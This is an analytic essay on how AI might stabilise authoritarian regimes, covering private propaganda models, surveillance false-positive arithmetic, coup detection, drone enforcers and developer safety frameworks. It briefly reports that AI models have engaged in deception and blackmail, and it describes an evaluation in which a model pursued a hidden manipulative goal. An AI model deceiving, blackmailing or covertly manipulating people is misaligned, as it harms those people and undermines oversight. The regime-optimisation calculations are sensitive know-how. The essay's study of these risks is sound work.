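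If a government approved only one AI assistant, a schoolteacher who got her news from it couldn't switch to the version her more sceptical colleague received. But for tailored messages to work, the government would still have to know how sceptical she was and stop the two of them from comparing answers.

### When different messages work better

Private messages can be more useful to a ruler when each person's decision depends on what others will do. *Global Manipulation by Local Obfuscation* (Li, Song and Zhao, 2022) models a regime that falls if the number of people who attack it exceeds its strength. In the model, the regime does best by telling some people its true strength and telling others that it is slightly stronger. Giving everyone the same information always works less well, and is sometimes useless.

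Suppose it would take 40 protesters to bring down the regime, and the government privately tells some people 40 and others 42. Those who hear 42 become a little more reluctant to protest. Those who hear 40 know that others may have heard a higher number and may be less likely to come, so they become more reluctant too. If the government told everyone 42, people who knew that it usually added two could subtract two to get the true number.

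The government doesn't need a model of each citizen for this, because the citizens in the theory are all alike and it could decide at random who hears which number. But the theory assumes that people decide at the same time, without comparing what they heard, and that they understand how the government chooses its messages. Real people may be more gullible than the theory assumes, or may ignore the messages.

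Elections give a more extreme result. *Social Media and Democracy* (2022) models someone who sends a separate private signal to each voter in a very large electorate. The effects of luck cancel out across so many voters, so he can either secure the result he wants whatever the facts are, or not change the result at all, depending on the voters. Unlike protesters, voters don't risk prison if too few others agree with them, so we can infer little from this result about whether private messages could stop a protest.

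Private information can also work against the ruler. In Chris Edmond's *Information Manipulation, Coordination, and Regime Change*, citizens are unsure how hard the regime would be to overthrow, and the regime can pay for propaganda that makes it look stronger. A large enough amount of information helps the regime survive, but more reliable information can hurt it. Large numbers of AI-written posts would add to the amount of information, while a clear video of an empty police station would make it more reliable.

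The opposition can send messages too. In *Public Communication in Regime Change games*, Lukyanov and Makhmudova (2025) model a contest in which both sides can pay to influence what each citizen privately believes about the regime's strength. They find that a regime about to collapse should spend nothing on propaganda, while its opponents should spend something. They assume that citizens take all these messages at face value, and that neither side knows how many people will protest no matter what. A real government might also block the opposition's messages.

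Private messages are hard to keep private because citizens can pass them on. If the government tells one neighbour that it would take 40 protesters to bring it down and tells another that it would take 42, they can discover the lie by comparing messages. *Authoritarian Propaganda and Social Networks* finds that propaganda is most effective when people share either almost no news with each other or almost all of it. A regime may even do better to target people with few connections than those at the centre of a network.

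## Capability thresholds that would change regime stability

A *capability threshold* is a level of AI ability beyond which a risk changes in kind or becomes much larger. Systems that send private messages people can compare with their neighbours' are probably below any such threshold, but more capable systems might cross one. Five abilities would matter most to how long regimes last: reading beliefs that people hide, tailoring messages so that they persuade much better, running a trusted assistant that has no rivals, finding the few insiders who could topple the ruler, and replacing human enforcers with machines.

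### Reading beliefs that people hide

Testing whether a program can infer what silent people really think requires comparing its predictions with their actual views. Researchers could give the program old phone and purchase records of people who have since left the country, then ask those people anonymously what they thought of the government before they left. The program would have to distinguish discontented emigrants from those who left for a job, not just detect that someone was planning to leave. A government could do a cruder check after a protest by looking up the scores the program had already given the people who came.

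Nobody has published either test, so there is no good evidence that any system can identify a schoolteacher who has never told anyone what she thinks.

False positives are a smaller problem when a government is looking for silent discontent than when it is looking for rare threats, because silent discontent may be common. Suppose 40% of a million people privately oppose the government, and a program classifies 90% of both opponents and supporters correctly. It would flag 360,000 opponents and 60,000 supporters, so 86% of the people on the list would be opponents. But no government could arrest 420,000 of a million people, and the list would not show which of them would ever act.

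Knowing how many people oppose him might be more useful to a ruler than knowing who they are. If he knew that 40% of the people opposed him and not 10%, he would be less likely to mistake applause for support, as Ceaușescu did, and could make concessions or mobilise his forces in time. That would make surprise uprisings much rarer. It would not save a ruler who refused to act on what he learned, as Honecker did.

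This would be a new kind of control, because people who keep quiet are currently safe from everything except a guess.

### When a false alarm is only a message

The accuracy a program needs depends on what the government does to the people it flags. A loose setting angers innocent people, while a strict one misses real threats. This calibration dilemma is worst when the government arrests those it flags.

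The program in the earlier example flags 99 real threats and 9,999 harmless people in a population of a million. Suppose the police arrest everyone on the list, and each wrongful arrest turns four friends or relatives against the government. Now suppose the police instead send everyone on the list a message that keeps only one in five real threats at home but turns only one in 50 harmless recipients against the government.

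| | Arrests | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Threats stopped | 99 | 20 |
| New opponents | 40,000 | 200 |
| New opponents for each threat stopped | 400 | 10 |

These rates are invented, but they show that a message can be much less effective than an arrest and still be the better choice for the regime. Some messages would annoy almost nobody, such as an offer of free cinema tickets for the afternoon of a march.

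Threatening messages lose their force if no punishment follows, as many Iranian women discovered, so the police would still have to arrest some people. If ten thousand people in a city of a million received these messages, they would also soon find out about each other.

In *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?*, Truex interviewed Jennifer Pan and Molly Roberts, two political scientists who study Chinese censorship. Pan argued that Chinese officials' incentives already lead them to accept many false positives to avoid missing a real threat. Roberts pointed out that more accurate surveillance might cause less backlash and so be more effective. Sending people messages instead of arresting them could also reduce backlash, even if accuracy didn't improve. A government could therefore use a mediocre program long before anyone builds one that reads hidden beliefs, though it would only make an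 old kind of intimidation cheaper.

### A large and lasting gain from tailoring

Personalisation would change a regime's prospects if tailored arguments were still, say, ten percentage points more persuasive than equally good untailored ones after six months, among people who had also heard the other side. The ten-point threshold is arbitrary, but it is roughly the effect of a whole conversation with AI today.

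Current results are nowhere near it. Suppose a conversation moves someone by ten points and about 40% of the effect is left after a month, as in the large British experiment. That leaves four points. Tailoring added 0.43 points to the immediate effect, so if its contribution fades at the same rate, what remains of it is

0.43 × 0.4 ≈ 0.17 points.

In a later experiment, about 14% of the AI's effect remained after five to ten months. At that rate, 0.06 points of the effect of tailoring would remain. For ten points to remain, tailoring would have to add about 71 points at first on a 100-point scale.

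One conversation is unlikely to have a large and lasting effect unless tailored persuasion fades much more slowly than other persuasion. An assistant that adapts to its user over months would be more likely to have such an effect, but nobody has tested this.

Competition would also reduce the effect. Pan told Truex that she doubts the experimental results will carry over to real elections, where every party will use AI. Her doubt applies less to a dictator, who can silence the other parties.

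An effect of this size would make uprisings less likely, because fewer people would want one, and would help rulers who could lose an election. It would meet condition (b), that a system moves a person further than an untailored effort would.

### A trusted assistant with no rivals

China already has much of the control this would require. Roberts compares today's AI to television before cable, when most people got their information from a few channels that governments could easily co-opt. China can block ChatGPT, and most people there will then use an approved model such as DeepSeek.

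It is less clear that people trust these assistants on politics. Pan once asked DeepSeek about tickets for a section of the Great Wall, and the whole chat vanished when Mao Zedong came up. Users can tell from censorship this clumsy that there is something to hide. Carrozza and colleagues similarly argue that deleting a social media post can signal that something important has happened.

A year-long experiment would provide good evidence that a government had crossed this threshold if a slanted assistant changed the politics of people who had no access to another one. A crisis would be a harder test. If a bank closed, its customers might ask the assistant, or a cousin who worked there, whether their savings were safe. If most believed the assistant over the cousin, the government would have a means of influence that newspapers have never provided.

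People can still get around such a channel. Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their models (the numbers that determine how a model behaves), so anyone with the skill and a suitable computer can retrain one to discuss forbidden subjects. Pan thinks this gives citizens real independence. But most people use whatever app is on their phone, and the government could order companies to stop publishing weights.

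A trusted AI assistant with no competitors would mainly protect a regime from uprisings, by keeping people from learning how many others share their complaint. State television also had a captive audience, so the assistant would be a new kind of control only if it also used what it knew about each user to change that person's views more than giving everyone the same slant would.

### Finding the few who matter most

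Insiders carried out 68% of the removals in Svolik's count of fallen leaders, so a ruler has good reason to target his own officers and officials first. Roberts suggested to Truex that targeting might have no effect on average but still affect "a few people who are really important".

False alarms are also less of a problem in a small search. Suppose a country has 2,000 senior officers, ten of whom are plotting a coup. A program that is 99% accurate would flag the ten and about 20 loyal officers, so about a third of those flagged would be plotters, compared with fewer than one in a hundred in the search of a million people. Investigators could examine all 30 officers closely within weeks.

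Each mistake would be more dangerous, though, because a loyal general who learns that the ruler suspects him has a new reason to plot. The ruler could avoid this by acting gently when the evidence is weak, such as by making the general an ambassador. He would need to know what each man would accept as an honour rather than an insult, and a per-citizen model might predict that.

A documented case of software identifying a plot before any informer did would show that such software works. So would a fall in coup attempts among regimes that adopted it, compared with similar regimes that did not. No such evidence is public, but a government that caught plotters this way would have little reason to publicize it.

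There is more evidence about protesters. Bernard (2026), in *Researchers Detail How AI Systems Can Enable Authoritarianism*, describes a study of six systems by Jeba Sania, Marta Ziosi and Fazl Barez. One of the systems, Sfera, lets passengers on the Moscow Metro pay by facial recognition. According to the study, police used it to find people who had joined earlier protests and arrest them before the next one. This relied on a record of what people had already done, and a general planning his first coup has no such record.

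Software that could detect secret disloyalty would give a ruler a new kind of control over a small group, such as his generals. Without that ability, it would add little, since rulers have always been able to afford to spy on their generals. Either way, it would protect the ruler from coups only if he could trust whoever ran it. Vladimir Semichastny, the head of the KGB, helped Brezhnev remove Khrushchev in 1964. A KGB program that listed disloyal officials would not have saved Khrushchev, because Semichastny could have removed his own name and used the rest of the list to find allies.

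### Machines in place of enforcers

Amodei imagines millions or billions of armed drones, coordinated by powerful AI, that could follow every citizen around. He mainly fears that a handful of people could operate them without anyone else's cooperation. Soldiers' refusal to obey, which brought down Ceaușescu, would then no longer threaten a ruler.

The clearest proof that AI could replace soldiers in keeping a regime in power would be a regime that survived a huge uprising even though most of its soldiers refused to act. Iran in January 2026 was not an example, because people did the shooting. An earlier warning sign would be a city where machines made most of the arrests for months.

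Killing will probably be easier to automate than policing. Armed drones exist, although Amodei noted in January 2026 that those in Ukraine were not yet fully autonomous. A drone can fire into a crowd, but it cannot search a flat, carry a struggling man to a van or run a prison. Rulers also depend on people's work. In late 1978, striking oil workers cut off much of the Shah of Iran's income. Killing them with drones would not have restored oil production, so a ruler would be fully safe from strikes only if machines could also do the strikers' jobs.

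Partial automation might weaken enforcers' ability to refuse much sooner than full automation could replace them. Bernard reports a study's finding that Lavender, an Israeli military system for identifying suspected militants, let users follow its recommendations with little human review. A person still approves each decision but may hardly consider it. Even without replacing anyone, this would ease the last-mile problem, in which a government can identify offenders but needs willing people to deal with them.

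A machine army would still need loyal people. It might take a thousand programmers and mechanics instead of a hundred thousand soldiers, and a ruler could pay and watch a thousand people much more easily. But one of them alone might be able to disable the whole force or turn it against the ruler. A government that relied on foreign AI would also be vulnerable because the supplier could cut it off, a point Pan makes about surveillance software.

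AI systems might not obey either. Amodei writes that AI models have engaged in deception and blackmail and remain hard to control. A dictator who replaced his army with AI would depend for his survival on how training had shaped its behavior.

Of the five abilities, this one would change regime stability the most. It would meet condition (c), removing the need for human enforcers, and would help the regime against both uprisings and coups, since a rebellious general would have few troops to command. It would also give plotters a new target, because whoever seized the control system would control the whole army.

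### What developers and regulators measure

AI companies publish frameworks that describe the abilities they consider dangerous and what they will do when a model has them. The abilities relevant to political control involve manipulation.

Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the critical level for manipulation if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations, in a way that could reasonably be expected to add to severe harm. Google measures this against a world without generative AI. It calls the level exploratory and gives no number for "substantially". The framework, published in April, added lower warning levels for some other dangers but not for manipulation. It was still the newest version in late September, according to *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026).

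Google recommends only moderate protection against theft for a model that reaches this level, partly because the harm would develop slowly and society could defend itself. That is reasonable for a country with a free press, but an authoritarian government could shut down the newspapers and civic groups this defence depends on.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) describes how Google DeepMind tests for this ability. In nine experiments, 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India considered a public policy, an investment or a health supplement. Some talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which the researchers had given a hidden goal of steering them towards one option. In one version, the researchers also told it to use manipulative techniques, such as appeals to guilt or fear. A control group read cards slanted the same way.

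On public policy, both versions of the AI persuaded more people than the cards did. The version told to manipulate used manipulative techniques in 30.3% of its replies, compared with 8.8% for the other, but it was not clearly more persuasive. Counting manipulative techniques is therefore a poor way to predict how many people a model will persuade. On health, the version not told to manipulate was less likely than the cards to strengthen people's existing beliefs. Results in India differed from those in the other two countries in 22 of 24 comparisons, so a safe result in Britain may be a poor guide to the risk in India, and a worse one to the risk in Iran.

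The conversations had to last only five exchanges, and the researchers measured their effects immediately afterwards. The test therefore provides little evidence about the effects of using an assistant for a year. It also did not cover threats.

OpenAI's earlier framework tracked persuasion alongside cyberattacks, weapons and model autonomy. It defined the highest level of persuasion as a model that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief that went against their own interests. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dropped the category that April. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that the company would instead rely on its rules for how models behave, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

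OpenAI's reason was that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm. Zvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, called this argument "entirely unpersuasive", since a company still has its own duty even if society also needs to respond to persuasion. Shyam Krishna, a researcher at RAND Europe, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators. Personalisation results since then give OpenAI some support, but they concern weaker models and much shorter contact than its highest level was meant to cover.

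Californian and European rules then led OpenAI to address the subject again. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to comply with them, includes harmful manipulation. OpenAI still treats the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that by August the company was rewriting that framework because a model had come close to a critical level for cyberattacks.

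Whether a safety framework covers this threat depends on how it defines harm. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI defines a systemic risk as a single incident that could kill more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage. If so, an assistant that made a whole country more obedient over ten years would not qualify. The evaluation group METR's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), which follows the European Union's code of practice, uses a broader definition that includes large-scale harm to fundamental rights or to society. It names harmful manipulation as one of four main risks.

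The EU code is voluntary. Its safety chapter applies only to the few companies with the most advanced models, according to the European Commission's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page. Akbulut and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act bans some manipulation, but only where it causes or is likely to cause significant harm.

These rules are mostly meant to stop outsiders from misusing a company's model. They offer little protection where the government controls the company, or where the police run a downloaded model on their own computers. Since even a small model can be persuasive, a police force would not need the advanced models that the EU code covers.

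Model refusals are also an unreliable safeguard. FAR.AI's *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* found that GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 agreed to argue for clearly harmful positions less than 10% of the time, while Gemini 3 Pro almost never refused. Newer models may behave differently, and a government that trained its own model would not train it to refuse.

Google's framework has no level for identifying secret dissidents, predicting which officers are disloyal or commanding armed drones. A model could therefore become much better at helping a dictator in these ways without reaching any of Google's levels for misuse.

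### Forecasts of permanent autocracy

Amodei thinks AI could make autocracies extremely difficult to reform or overthrow. He argues that defences, such as drones to fight drones, would require comparably powerful AI, which rival states might have but an autocracy's own citizens would not. The world could therefore reach a stable balance between great powers and still contain several dictatorships that nobody inside them could remove. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that AI this powerful might be only one or two years away, or considerably further.

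Page (2026), in *AI and democracy*, describes a similar danger in which a government assigns an AI agent to every citizen to watch for early signs of disloyalty and issue warnings. But Page gives equal weight to a future in which AI agents work for citizens. In Brazil in 2016, for example, activists built a program called Rosie that flagged politicians' suspicious expense claims and published them.

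Roberts hopes that AI could do some of the work of the civic groups that China has largely crushed. A few people could use it to search thousands of government documents for evidence against a local official in court, without forming an organisation that the police could ban. Such tools would help most against local corruption, which the central government may also want to expose. They would help less against the ruler himself, because someone in a dictatorship would have to risk prison to publish the findings, whereas the activists in Brazil could publish theirs safely.

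Pan and Roberts doubt that AI inherently favours governments. They recall that people once called social media a liberation technology, and that both activists and governments then learned to use it. They expect the same contest with AI, with dissidents adapting to each new form of surveillance.

Carrozza and colleagues are also sceptical about permanent dictatorship, partly because China's control still relies on neighbourhood committees, local officials and police stations. They worry more about partly autocratic countries, whose leaders can now buy ready-made surveillance systems instead of spending decades building what China has. AI might therefore create more autocracies even if it does not make existing ones last longer.

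Much of this disagreement arises because the two sides are considering different AI capabilities. Pan and Roberts discussed censorship, propaganda and surveillance, mostly using existing AI. Their doubts count heavily against Amodei's prediction of mass brainwashing, because experiments on persuasion have found little gain from tailoring. But their doubts have little bearing on his argument about machines that obey orders soldiers would refuse. The history of social media is a weak guide to that argument because social media did not replace soldiers.

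Permanence would also require a very low yearly risk of collapse. Suppose a regime has a 5% chance of falling each year, which gives it an even chance of lasting about 14 years. Protests brought down 23% of the regimes that fell between 2000 and 2017. If AI removed that risk and left the others unchanged, the yearly chance would drop to just under 4%, and the regime would have an even chance of lasting about 18 years. To have a 90% chance of lasting a century, it would need a yearly chance of about 0.1%. To get there, it would have to become almost immune to coups, lost elections, foreign invasion and fights over who succeeds a dead ruler, as well as protests.
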